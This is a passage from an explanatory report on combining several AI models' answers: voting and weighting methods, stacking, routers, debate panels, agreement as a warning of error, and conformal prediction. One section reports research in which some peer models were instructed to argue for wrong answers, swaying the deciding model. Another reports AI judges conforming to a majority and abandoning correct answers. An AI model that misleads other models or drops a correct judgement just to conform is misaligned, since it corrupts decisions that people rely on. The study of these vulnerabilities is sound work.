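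The formula assumes that yes and no are equally likely before any model answers. If 90% of brackets hold, the engineer should add 2.20 to the yes side, as if one more 90% model had voted yes. More seriously, the formula treats every model as a separate source, so if two models always give the same answer, the vote counts their evidence twice.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

The engineer normally needs brackets that have already been tested on the rig to set the weights, and there may be none. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate each model's accuracy from the pattern of agreement alone. Their method estimates the accuracies from the current best guesses at the true answers, recalculates those guesses from the accuracies, and repeats until the numbers stop changing.

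Suppose models A, B and C each predict whether 40 untested brackets will hold or break. The majority predicts that 20 will hold and 20 will break. In each group of 20, A agrees with the majority on 19 brackets, and B and C agree with it on 15 each. If we provisionally treat the majority's answers as true, A is right 95% of the time and its vote carries odds of 19:1. B and C are right 75% of the time, so their votes carry odds of 3:1. When A and B predict that a bracket will hold and C predicts that it will break, the odds that it will hold are 19 × 3 ÷ 3, or 19:1.

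| Answers of A, B and C | Brackets | Majority | Probability of holding after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 9 | Holds | 99.4% |
| Yes, yes, no | 5 | Holds | 95% |
| Yes, no, yes | 5 | Holds | 95% |
| No, yes, yes | 1 | Holds | 32% |

The other 20 brackets mirror these. In the last row, A's no outweighs the yeses of B and C, so the method reverses the majority. The next round starts from these probabilities instead of the majority's answers. A's estimated accuracy rises to 95.6%, and B and C's falls to 71.3%.

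The full method keeps a separate error rate for each true answer, so it can represent a model that almost never passes a weak bracket but often rejects a sound one. In this example, the error rates are the same for weak and sound brackets.

Dawid and Skene assumed that the models' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Suppose instead that B and C are near-copies that always agree. They then form the majority on every bracket, so the first step rates both as perfect and counts every disagreement against A, even if A is the only accurate model. Further rounds cannot correct this, because the calculation uses no outside information.

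Kohli found a milder failure in the panel of nine language-model judges. On the main test, the Dawid-Skene method was right on 70.7% of items, compared with 72.0% for a plain vote. Kohli attributes the loss to correlation between the judges, which distorted the method's error estimates. On a test with only two possible answers, the method slightly outperformed the vote, 89.5% to 88.7%.

### Learning the weights from labelled cases

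Stacking, which dates from 1992, trains a small second model on labelled cases. This model takes the members' answers as inputs and learns which combination best predicts the known answers. The members should not have trained on these cases, because a member that has memorised them looks better than it is and gets too much weight.

The usual danger is having too few labelled cases for the number of weights. StackingNet, the version of stacking that Li and colleagues designed, reduces this danger by learning very little. For numerical estimates it computes

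final estimate = *w*₁*h*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*,

where the *h*s are the members' estimates, the *w*s are their weights and *b* is a constant correction. Neither the weights nor the correction may be negative.

Forbidding negative weights greatly reduced the error in one task, where ten models rated photographs of faces from 1 to 7 on thirteen traits, such as how happy the person looked. StackingNet learned from fourteen labelled photographs. Ordinary linear regression, which allows negative weights, missed the human ratings by 1.64 points on average. The restriction cut the error to 0.61, and the complete StackingNet reached 0.51.

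In their best-known test, Li and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, to rate four sets of 1,000 research papers submitted to AI conferences. The target for each paper was the combined rating of its human reviewers. Each model alone was further from that target than individual reviewers were. StackingNet then learned to combine the models' ratings using ten papers with known ratings. It had the lowest error of all the AI methods on all four sets and did about as well as the average reviewer, or better. More labelled papers improved it only slightly, and papers from the previous year's conference also worked as training cases.

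Ten papers were probably enough because most of the models other than GPT-5 rated papers too high, and correcting that shared error takes few numbers. The result is weaker evidence that the combination can tell good papers from bad ones, because if most papers get middling ratings, a rule that gives every paper the average rating of the ten labelled ones could also come close. Li and colleagues compared StackingNet with a plain average of the models, which cannot correct the shared error, but not with a constant rating.

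### StackingNet on eight classification tests

For questions with fixed options, StackingNet adds up the weights of the models that chose each option and returns the option with the highest total. The supervised version learns the weights from known answers to 10% of the questions, along with the unlabelled questions. The unsupervised version, which has no known answers, can start from how often each model agrees with the unweighted vote. It then shifts weight towards the models that disagree least with the combined answer.

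Li and colleagues tested both versions with ten language models from 2023 or earlier. The scores below are balanced accuracies, in percent. They average the accuracy for each true answer, so a model gains nothing by always choosing the most common answer.

| Test | Best single model | Plain vote | StackingNet without labels | StackingNet with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 89.2 | 87.3 | 89.2 | 89.8 |
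| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 65.1 | 64.4 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| Matching product listings (EntityMatching) | 95.8 | 92.0 | 95.2 | 96.2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 96.3 | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.1 |
| Support for a legal argument (LegalSupport) | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.9 | 65.1 |
| Law-school admission test (LSAT) | 24.4 | 21.6 | 21.4 | 19.9 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 59.5 | 54.6 | 54.4 | 58.8 |
| Varied text labelling (RAFT) | 88.6 | 88.1 | 88.3 | 89.2 |

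These figures do not support Li and colleagues' claim that aggregation "consistently outperforms even the best standalone models". Without labels, the best single model beat StackingNet on five of the eight tests. With labels, the best single model still won on three (LegalSupport, LSAT and MMLU). Where the supervised version won, it led by less than one percentage point. The LSAT questions have five options, so guessing scores 20%, and the models performed too poorly on them for any set of weights to help.

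On MMLU, learning from labels raised the score about four points above the plain vote, but the result was still just below the best model's. Most of the gain came from giving weak models less influence. The choice among methods that don't use labels hardly mattered. Li and colleagues tried thirteen of them on MMLU, including Dawid-Skene, and all scored between 53.9% and 55.1%.

The comparison with the best single model is somewhat unfair to StackingNet, because identifying that model required the results of the whole test. Someone with only ten labelled questions for each possible answer could easily pick the wrong one. Li and colleagues found that rankings based directly on so few questions were unstable, while StackingNet's weights usually ranked the models more reliably. A buyer who cannot tell which model is best can therefore use learned weights to reduce the risk of relying on the wrong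 one.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the weights could expose a faulty model, by adding one that answered at random in one experiment and reversing the best model's answers in another. When the models were ranked from lowest weight to highest, the faulty one was almost always in the first half. This ranking is useful for finding a broken connection or a tampered service, but someone may still have to check five models to find the faulty one. Both faults were also easy to detect because they made the model disagree with the rest. A model that shares the panel's mistakes keeps its weight because it agrees with the others.

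The theory behind StackingNet, like the Dawid-Skene method, assumes that models' errors are independent given the true answer. Li and colleagues think this assumption is becoming more realistic as separate companies develop their own models, but measurements of shared errors suggest otherwise. Kohli's panel fell well short of the accuracy that nine independent judges would have reached. Neither Dawid-Skene nor accuracy-based weights closed more than 11% of that gap on any of four tests. A third method, which used the measured error correlations to set the weights, closed 21% on one test but did worse than a plain vote on another.

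Weights can keep many weak models from outvoting a strong one, as they did with the nine small models in Rozza and colleagues' experiment. But if all the judges choose the same wrong answer, any set of positive weights will still produce that answer.

### Routers

A router predicts from the question which model is most likely to answer it correctly, then consults only that model. Developers usually train the router on questions with records of which models answered correctly. This approach depends on the question containing some indication of which model will do better.

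On the Colombian law questions, a perfect router would have beaten the best single model by almost eight percentage points. In tests so far, however, actual routers have achieved almost none of the possible gain.

A small example shows how hard routing is. Suppose model A answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 86. Both are right on 80, only A on 10, only B on 6, and neither on 4. A perfect router would score 96. The choice of model matters on only 16 questions, and always using A gets 10 of those right, so the router must pick the right model on more than 62.5% of them to beat A alone. If it does so on 75%, it scores 92, which captures a third of the possible gain over A.

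Those 16 questions are also hard to recognise in advance. Models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so when one model succeeds where another fails, there may be no pattern for a router to learn. On multiple-choice tests, part of the apparent gain comes from lucky guesses, which no router can predict from the question. A router is more likely to work well when its models have clearly different specialities, such as one for metals and one for plastics.

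### A model that writes the final answer

A synthesising model reads the question and all the members' answers, usually with their reasons, and writes the final answer. Perplexity's Model Council uses this design. A synthesising model needs no labelled cases and can handle answers of any form. Unlike a vote or a router, it can also return a correct answer that no member gave, so the panel's all-wrong rate does not limit its accuracy. However, nobody can inspect how much weight it gives each member's answer, and that weight may depend on how the answer is phrased.

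*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily other models sway the model that makes the final decision. The deciding model read five peers' answers, each with a one-sentence reason. The researchers instructed some peers to argue for the same wrong answer and left the others to answer honestly.

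Reading answers from five honest peers generally improved a model's accuracy a little. On university-level science and mathematics questions, GPT-4o was right 46.8% of the time alone and 53.8% of the time after reading five answers from copies of itself. Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller model, did not improve. Accuracy fell as misleading peers replaced honest ones.

| Misleading peers out of five | GPT-4o, science and mathematics | GPT-4o, ambiguous questions about race | o4-mini, ambiguous questions about race |
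|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 47.8% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 88.2% | 66.8% |
| 4 | 29.3% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 19.5% | 23.7% | 27.8% |

The ambiguous questions test for prejudice. Their text does not contain enough information to answer, so the correct choice is always "unknown". GPT-4o and o4-mini answered them almost perfectly until the misleading peers formed a majority. Accuracy then fell steeply, even for o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers.

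Ko and colleagues present these results as a serious vulnerability, but a plain vote would do worse. When three of the five peers give the same wrong answer, a vote is always wrong, while GPT-4o was still right on 88% of the questions about race. The synthesising model's real disadvantage is that factors other than the number of votes can sway it.

Length is one factor that can make a misleading peer more persuasive. A single misleading peer that wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B by about ten points on questions where the text did contain the answer. Stronger peers were also more persuasive. With three misleading peers, Qwen2.5 7B was right on 75% of the social questions if the peers were copies of itself, 70% if they were the larger Qwen model and 67% if they were GPT-4o. Appeals to expertise or logic had little extra effect on the smaller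 Qwen model but misled the larger one on academic questions.

All of these models are now old, and models combined in practice rarely give deliberately misleading answers. But three models that share an error can also give the same wrong answer, each with plausible reasons. An engineer who uses a synthesising model can at least remove the models' names, limit every answer to the same length, and keep the original votes for comparison.

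### Sharing evidence and copying the majority

Discussion can improve a panel's answer if one model has information that the others missed. Suppose three models predict that a bracket will hold and two predict that it will break. One of the two points out that the drawing specifies the annealed form of the alloy, which is much weaker. The others check the drawing, confirm this, and change their answers. The new answer deserves more confidence because it takes into account a fact that anyone can check.

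The same panel might also become unanimous because the two dissenting models switch their votes to match the majority. In the engineer's original panel, five independent yeses gave odds of 1,024:1, but three yeses and two noes gave only 4:1. If the two models switched just to conform, the evidence still supports odds of only 4:1, but someone who sees only the final votes would read it as 1,024:1.

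*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate and group discussion. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about technical subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Human or AI judges chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. Some judges then voted as a group or discussed the question with each other.

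Reading a debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing one expert argue for one side did not help. People who then discussed the debate with each other did not improve further; they were right 63.0% of the time after reading it and 62.2% after the discussion. The largest improvement came from weighting each person's vote by their stated confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

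Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could have been due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The models probably knew many of the facts already. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, the debaters could read a text the judge could not see, and AI judges benefited.

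The researchers gave each AI judge on a panel either a true or a false general belief about the subject. One side always had a majority of one, so panels of three split two to one and panels of seven split four to three. Half of the panels began with a false majority, so the accuracies below are close to 50%.

| How the AI panel decided | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| Vote, identical models | 53.8% | 56.3% |
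| Vote weighted by confidence, identical models | 55.3% | 62.1% |
| Discussion, identical models | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| Discussion until all agree, identical models | 44.0% | Not tested |
| Discussion, mixed models | 63.1% | 64.3% |

None of the differences between three and seven judges was statistically significant. Requiring agreement lowered accuracy the most, mainly in panels that began with a correct majority. Their accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% during the discussion.

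The mixed panels did best partly because they were more accurate from the start. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven identical models lost about three points, a drop that could be due to chance. The mixed panels also used judges with different invented backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the models or the backgrounds made the difference. Carro and colleagues did not test votes by mixed panels, so the table doesn't show whether a mixed panel should discuss a question or just vote on it.

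The judges seem to have changed their answers largely to conform. The judges on each panel had all read the same debate, so discussion could add little new evidence. In panels of three identical models, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the rules required agreement, 54% of minority judges gave in.

In the same panels, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer (26% of the time) than to give up a wrong answer for the right one (18%). In mixed panels of seven, the pattern reversed, with 11% abandoning the right answer and 28% adopting it. A mixed panel can therefore gain from discussion, but the engineer should record every model's answer before the discussion starts. When a model switches, the engineer can then look for the fact or calculation that changed its answer and check it independently.

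### A claim of 3.4 errors per million

Six Sigma is a manufacturing standard, developed at Motorola, that allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Lyzr claim to meet this standard by having cheap language models vote.

Their system divides a task, such as checking an invoice against a contract, into small steps. Five models answer each step, and a program groups answers that are close in meaning, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same vote. If the largest group has at least 60% of the votes, a language model picks from that group the answer it judges most correct and complete. Otherwise the system asks for four more answers at a time, up to thirteen in all.

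The calculation behind the claim depends on strong assumptions, which Patel and colleagues state explicitly. Each answer must have less than a 50% chance of being wrong, errors in separate answers must be independent, and models that err must rarely choose the same wrong answer. The last assumption gives no protection on a yes/no step, where there is only one wrong answer.

If each model errs 5% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of five is wrong on 0.116% of steps. For thirteen models, the same formula gives about 1.0 error per million. Patel and colleagues report 3.4 per million, which is the Six Sigma target, not the result of their formula. They write that the defect rates follow directly from the formula and give no number of test cases, so their headline figure is calculated rather than measured.

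The system would miss the target on yes/no steps even if the errors were independent, because it rarely collects thirteen answers. The vote ends after five answers if four of them agree. At least four of five models would be wrong on about 30 steps per million, almost nine times the claimed rate.

The reported results also fit poorly with independent errors. If each of the five models erred independently on 5% of steps, two or more would be wrong on only 2.3% of steps, yet Patel and colleagues found that about 11% of steps had a contested vote. Errors may have clustered on hard steps, or the program may have treated some equivalent answers as different.

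Correlation does far more damage. Patel and colleagues report an error correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families, well below the averages of 0.34 to 0.39 that other studies found. They also give a formula for correlated errors, which assumes that all the models share one outcome in a fraction *r* of cases and err independently in the rest:

panel error = (1 − *r*) × independent panel error + *r* × error of one model.

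With a correlation of 0.08 and a 5% error rate, the second term alone is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million. That is more than a thousand times the claimed rate, and adding models cannot reduce it. Patel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the design can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. They made an algebraic slip, and their expression gives the smallest allowable value of 1 − *r* instead of the largest allowable value of *r*. With thirteen models, the correct limit on the correlation is about 0.00005.

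They acknowledge that voting cannot correct a bias that all the models share. Voting may still make such a system much better than a single cheap model, and a fall from 50,000 errors per million to 4,000 would be worth having. But to support a rate of 3.4 per million with 95% confidence, they would have to test about 880,000 steps and find no errors.

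## Judging a single case: what agreement and disagreement reveal

Even a panel with a low, well-tested error rate gives some wrong answers, and an engineer can't tell from that rate which ones they are. If the panel is wrong on 5% of brackets, the engineer would like to test those brackets on the rig and skip the rest. Disagreement between the models is the obvious warning sign, but it helps only if the models disagree more often on the brackets the panel gets wrong.

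### Turning agreement into a score

The simplest agreement score is the share of answers that match the most common one. If four of five models name the same alloy, the score is 80%. The same calculation works for one model asked repeatedly, so 40 identical answers out of 50 also score 80%.

This score ignores how the remaining answers are split. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* uses one that takes the whole split into account:

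consistency = 1 − *H* / ln(*n*).

Here *n* is the number of answers and *H* is their entropy, which measures how spread out they are. To calculate *H*, multiply each distinct answer's share by the natural logarithm of that share, add up the results and reverse the sign. Consistency is 1 when five answers are identical and 0 when all five differ. Splits of 3–2 and 3–1–1 both score 60% on the simple measure, but the first has a consistency of 0.58 and the second 0.41.

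Neither score is the probability that the answer is right. On a yes/no question, five models always score at least 60% on the simple measure, even if they are all guessing.

### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve tests whether a score separates right answers from wrong ones, using cases with known answers. The tester accepts the panel's answers in order of agreement, from highest to lowest, and tracks the error rate as more cases are included. Coverage is the share of cases answered so far, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) traces the study of this trade-off to work by Chow in 1970.

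Suppose the engineer has 100 tested brackets and five models.

| Agreement | Brackets | Majority wrong | Coverage so far | Selective risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 50 | 2 | 50% | 4% |
| 4 of 5 | 30 | 6 | 80% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 20 | 8 | 100% | 16% |

The curve rises from 4% to 16%, so agreement is informative here. A useless score would give a risk of about 16% at every level of coverage, while a perfect one would rank all 16 errors last and keep the risk at zero until coverage passed 84%.

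Accuracy can also fall as a model's confidence rises. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) sorted questions by each model's own confidence instead of by agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.7% of all questions and on 98.7% of the 30% it was most confident about. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 85.3% overall, but on only 55.1% of its most confident 30% and 11.3% of its most confident 10%.

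### Fifty answers to every question

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, the largest test of agreement as a warning sign, used one model at a time. In it, 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected 50 answers to each of their assigned questions, or 265,000 answers in all. They used GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1, three OpenAI models that are now old. The questions were competition mathematics problems and graduate science questions with four answer options.

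In the study's twelve settings, the rank correlation between agreement and whether the most common answer was correct ranged from only 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no association. On the science questions, the correlation was lowest for GPT-4.1, the most consistent model.

| Model, science questions | Most common answer right | Results with at least 80% agreement | Share of those that were wrong |
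|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

Accepting only high-agreement answers raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 48% to just 52%. Its answers to the same question matched so often that the level of agreement varied little between questions. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, the same filter raised accuracy from 58% to 72%.

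Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. In a separate check on 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer stayed the same after the options were reshuffled on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. This is another reason to shuffle the options, in this case before every new sample.

Agreement was more useful for saving money. A rule that stopped sampling once a consensus formed used 60% fewer answers without losing accuracy.

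### Newer models: fewer errors, but most pass the filter

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions. The researchers changed each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, reordering the options or translating it, and checked whether the answer stayed the same. 5.8% of answers were wrong when consistency was at least 0.8, compared with 34% when it was lower. Consistency was therefore a much better sign of a correct answer than it had been for GPT-4.1.

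Keeping only the consistent answers reduced the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. But 60% of all the errors were still among the consistent answers, because about 90% of answers passed the filter and even a low error rate among that many produced a lot of errors.

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to perfect consistency only reduced consistent but wrong answers from 7.2% to 5.05% of all results. Checking against a second model would also miss many of these errors. GPT-5.5 and Claude were both consistently wrong on 159 of their 4,264 shared items, about three and a half times as many as the researchers expected if the models' errors were independent.

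The value of agreement between different models depends heavily on the subject. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) gave seven sets of questions to a panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5.

| Questions | Panel's answer right overall | Share with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 95.6% | 85% | 99.5% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 45.8% | about 48% | 70.2% |
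| Graduate science (GPQA) | 36.9% | about 13% | 76.9% |

On the science questions, the panel was twice as accurate when its answers were unanimous. But it was unanimous on only about 26 of the 198 questions, and six of those answers were graded as wrong. Liu examined all six and found that two were right but in a format the grading program rejected. That leaves four errors in 26, or 85% accuracy.

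In one of the four, all the models calculated that a particle in an accelerator makes 2,500 revolutions, while the answer key gave 3,536. Liu attributes the difference to an assumption all the models made when setting up the problem. Similarly, five models could all assume a steady load on a bracket that will vibrate in use.

Models can also agree closely on a judgement that experts would not make. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash to identify why pupils were struggling in mathematics tutoring sessions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, pairs of models scored between 0.76 and 0.78. Their majority vote scored 0.57 against the human reference answers, slightly below the best single model (0.60). The categories require interpretation, so not every difference from the reference answers is a clear error.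 Still, a buyer who saw only the agreement between models would have expected far better results.

### One model's doubts and another's surprise

Disagreement between models is not always a better warning of error than disagreement among repeated samples from one model. Liu compared the two using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. On one set of 30 mathematics problems, panels of different models were more accurate than repeated samples from one model, but their AUROC was 0.10 to 0.13 lower, meaning their scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

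*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) measured uncertainty by adding the differences in meaning between models' answers to the variation within one model's answers. The combined score generally outperformed scores based on one model alone, but it can still underestimate uncertainty if the models share the same biases.

A second model can also react to an answer without writing one of its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have it read the first model's answer and measure how improbable it finds each fragment of text:

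surprise = exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the second model gives to each fragment. If an answer has two fragments with probabilities of 90% and 80%, the surprise is 1.2. If they have probabilities of 50% and 2%, it is 10, which suggests an error.

On a test of academic knowledge, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. On trivia questions, the first model's uncertainty was sometimes the better signal. All the models were small, with at most eight billion parameters. The method requires access to the second model's probabilities and, like agreement, misses misconceptions that both models share.

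### Contradictory claims reveal some shared errors

Gorbett and colleagues define false agreement as two models accepting the same false claim. They found a way to prove that some false agreement exists without knowing any of the right answers. Their method uses pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "this bracket will hold 12 kilonewtons" and "this bracket will break under 12 kilonewtons". Each model judges the two claims separately. If both models accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one.

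In Gorbett and colleagues' example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In six of those, both models also accept the true claim, so the contradiction is visible. In the other four, they reject the true claim. The rate of false agreement is therefore 10%, but someone without an answer key can prove only that it is at least 6%.

Suppose that in 80 of the other 90 pairs, both models accept only the true claim, and that in the last 10 they disagree.

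| What the models do | Pairs | What the engineer can tell without an answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept both claims | 6 | They share an error |
| Both accept only the false claim | 4 | They agree |
| Both accept only the true claim | 80 | They agree |
| They disagree | 10 | At least one is wrong |

The engineer can send the six contradictory pairs and the ten disagreements to the rig. Of the 84 pairs that remain, four are wrong (4.8%), and nothing in the models' answers distinguishes them from the other 80. Asking more questions of the same kind would not reveal the four errors, because when a model is consistently wrong, its answers do not contradict each other.

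Gorbett and colleagues tested the method on fifteen models with published weights. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false agreements in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. They also read the models' judgements with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes internally. Both probes accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for the models' answers. The probes did better because they were individually more accurate, although their errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers.

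Pairing models from different families made little difference to false agreement. With one type of probe, the error correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Under the formula for joint errors, a lower correlation reduces only part of the overlap. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% between individual pairs, so an engineer should measure it for the particular pair being used.

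The researchers also trained a detector to find false claims among those that both models accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on. Between 31% and 48% of the claims it ranked in the most suspicious tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. On datasets it had not seen, the AUROC fell to about 0.65, and some versions did worse than chance. On a set of common misconceptions, 40% of the flagged claims were false, barely more than the 36% expected from random selection.

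Even on familiar data, a probe trained to tell true claims from false ones reached an AUROC of 0.90, higher than the detector's. If the engineer has enough labelled brackets to train a detector of shared errors, it may be better to use them to train a more accurate model.

### Answering only when four of five agree

An abstention rule turns an agreement score into a decision. The panel might answer only if at least four of its five models agree, and otherwise refer the case to a person or a test. A stricter rule always leads to more referrals, but the remaining answers are not always more reliable.

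The two invented five-model panels from earlier, one with independent errors and one with shared failures on 5% of brackets, show why.

| Rule | Independent errors: answered | Independent errors: answers wrong | 5% shared failures: answered | 5% shared failures: answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 33% | 0.1% | 45% | 11.1% |
| At least four agree | 74% | 0.9% | 83% | 6.3% |
| Follow the majority | 100% | 5.8% | 100% | 7.9% |

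When the models share failures, the strictest rule gives the least reliable answers because it rejects four-to-one votes, which are nearly always right. Compared with the four-vote rule, it sends 38 more brackets out of every hundred to the rig and catches only one more error in about 400 brackets.

Liu's panel did better on competition mathematics, where shared errors were rare. Answers on which at least three of the four models agreed were right 98.5% of the time and covered 94% of questions. Requiring all four to agree raised accuracy to 99.5% but lowered coverage to 85%. For every hundred questions, the stricter rule referred nine more and prevented about one error.

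### Voters that abstain when unsure

Individual models can abstain too. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, extends Condorcet's theorem to voters that first learn how reliable they are. Each voter answers a series of practice questions and finds out which answers were right. It then votes on the final question only if it is confident enough that its accuracy is above 50%.

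For example, suppose a voter with no initial opinion about its accuracy gets three of five practice questions right. By the standard calculation, there is now about a 66% probability that its accuracy is above 50%. It votes if the rule requires 50% confidence and abstains if the rule requires 75%.

Karge simulated groups in which half the voters were right 75% of the time and the other half 35%. Voters first answered 19 practice questions and abstained if they got fewer than 50% right. About 99% of the good voters took part, but only 9% of the bad ones. In a group of fifty, this raised the majority's accuracy from roughly 73% to 99%. Setting the threshold too high makes the group less accurate, because good voters also start to abstain.

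Karge proves that the majority's accuracy is at least

1 − exp(−*M*² / (2*S*)),

where *M* is the average lead of the right answer in votes. *S* adds up (*T* − 1)(2*p* − 1)² + 4 over all voters, where *p* is a voter's accuracy and *T* is the number of questions including the final one. The guarantee is very cautious. For the group of fifty it promises an accuracy of only 17%, and it would take almost 800 such voters to guarantee 95%.

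The theorem also assumes that voters' errors are independent, and Karge has not yet tested it on language models. Another limitation for someone judging a single bracket is that whether a voter abstains depends on its overall record, not on the question at hand. The rule therefore removes weak models from the panel, but a model that passes will vote on every bracket, including those made of an alloy it has no information about.

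### A list of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

A panel can return a short list of possible answers instead of choosing between one answer and none. Conformal prediction is a method for building lists that contain the right answer at a chosen rate, for example 90% of the time.

Suppose the engineer asks where a bracket will crack first: at the bolt hole, the weld, the bend or the edge. The panel gives a pooled probability for each location. The engineer also has 99 held-out brackets whose crack locations are known, and proceeds as follows:

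1. For each held-out bracket, record the probability that the panel gave to the true location.
2. Sort these 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th as the cutoff. Say it is 15%.
3. For a new bracket, list every location with a probability of at least 15%.

If the panel gives the bolt hole 70%, the weld 20%, the bend 6% and the edge 4%, the list contains the bolt hole and the weld.

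The guarantee holds because, if the new bracket comes from the same source as the old ones, the probability given to its true location is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That probability therefore has a 90% chance of ranking in the top 90, which puts it above the cutoff. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means the order in which the cases arrive carries no information.

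The models do not have to be calibrated or make independent errors. If they often share mistakes, they will more often give the true location a low probability, so the cutoff falls and the lists grow longer. If their predictions carry very little information, the lists may have to include all four locations.

The engineer should combine the models' probabilities first and then set one cutoff. If each model produces its own list and the panel votes on what to include, the final list can miss the right answer more often than the guarantee allows. Suppose four lists each miss the right answer on 20 of 100 cases, and the panel keeps only answers that appear on at least three lists. Two misses are then enough to lose the right answer, so the 80 misses could remove it in as many as 40 cases, leaving a hit rate as low as 60%. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) compared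 such rules for combining four scoring methods. Averaging the scores kept the hit rate within one percentage point of its target, while majority voting fell short of an 80% target.

### When the guarantee does not apply

The 90% is an average over all brackets. If a tenth of brackets use rare alloys, the lists could contain the right answer for 95% of brackets made of common alloys and only 45% of those made of rare ones, and the overall rate would still be 90%. An engineer would be wrong to rely on that figure for a bracket made of a rare alloy.

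The 90% average also covers lists of every length. If an engineer acts only when the list has one entry, those answers could be right less than 90% of the time. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* points to a related method, Learn then Test, that can limit the error rate among the answers a system accepts.

The guarantee can break if the cases change, for example if the factory starts using a new alloy, or if the models are run differently. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models on a broad knowledge test with a target hit rate of 90%. The hit rate was 90.2% when they set the cutoff using the same settings they later ran the models with. When they set it using a different temperature or degree of compression, the average hit rate fell to 63.9% and the worst was 50.8%, even though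 the questions and the trained models were the same.

In the bracket example, halving the temperature squares the ratios between the probabilities, so 70%, 20%, 6% and 4% become about 92%, 7%, 1% and 0.3%. If the cutoff stays at 15%, the weld drops off the list, even though the panel has no new information about the bracket.

The damage varied widely between models and datasets, and some changes made the lists longer than necessary instead. As a cautious remedy, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest finding a separate cutoff for every setting that might be used, then applying the one that admits the most answers. This makes the lists longer and covers only the settings tested. If a developer replaces one of the panel's models with a new version, the engineer has to set the cutoff again.

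## Weather and materials: combined models tested against measurements

Most of the tests so far used questions with an answer key, but in the physical sciences the answer is a measurement. Weather forecasters get new measurements every day, so they can check a combination of models within weeks and correct it when it drifts. Materials scientists often have no measurement of the material they want to simulate, so they can check their models only against another calculation. This makes agreement between models much easier to interpret in weather forecasting than in materials science.

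### Physics-based and AI weather models

Since the 1960s, weather services have made forecasts with computer models that solve the equations of atmospheric physics. Nobody knows the current state of the atmosphere exactly, so the services run a model many times with small changes to the starting conditions or to the model itself. The set of runs is called an ensemble. If 40 of 50 runs put tomorrow's temperature below freezing, the raw forecast is an 80% chance of frost.

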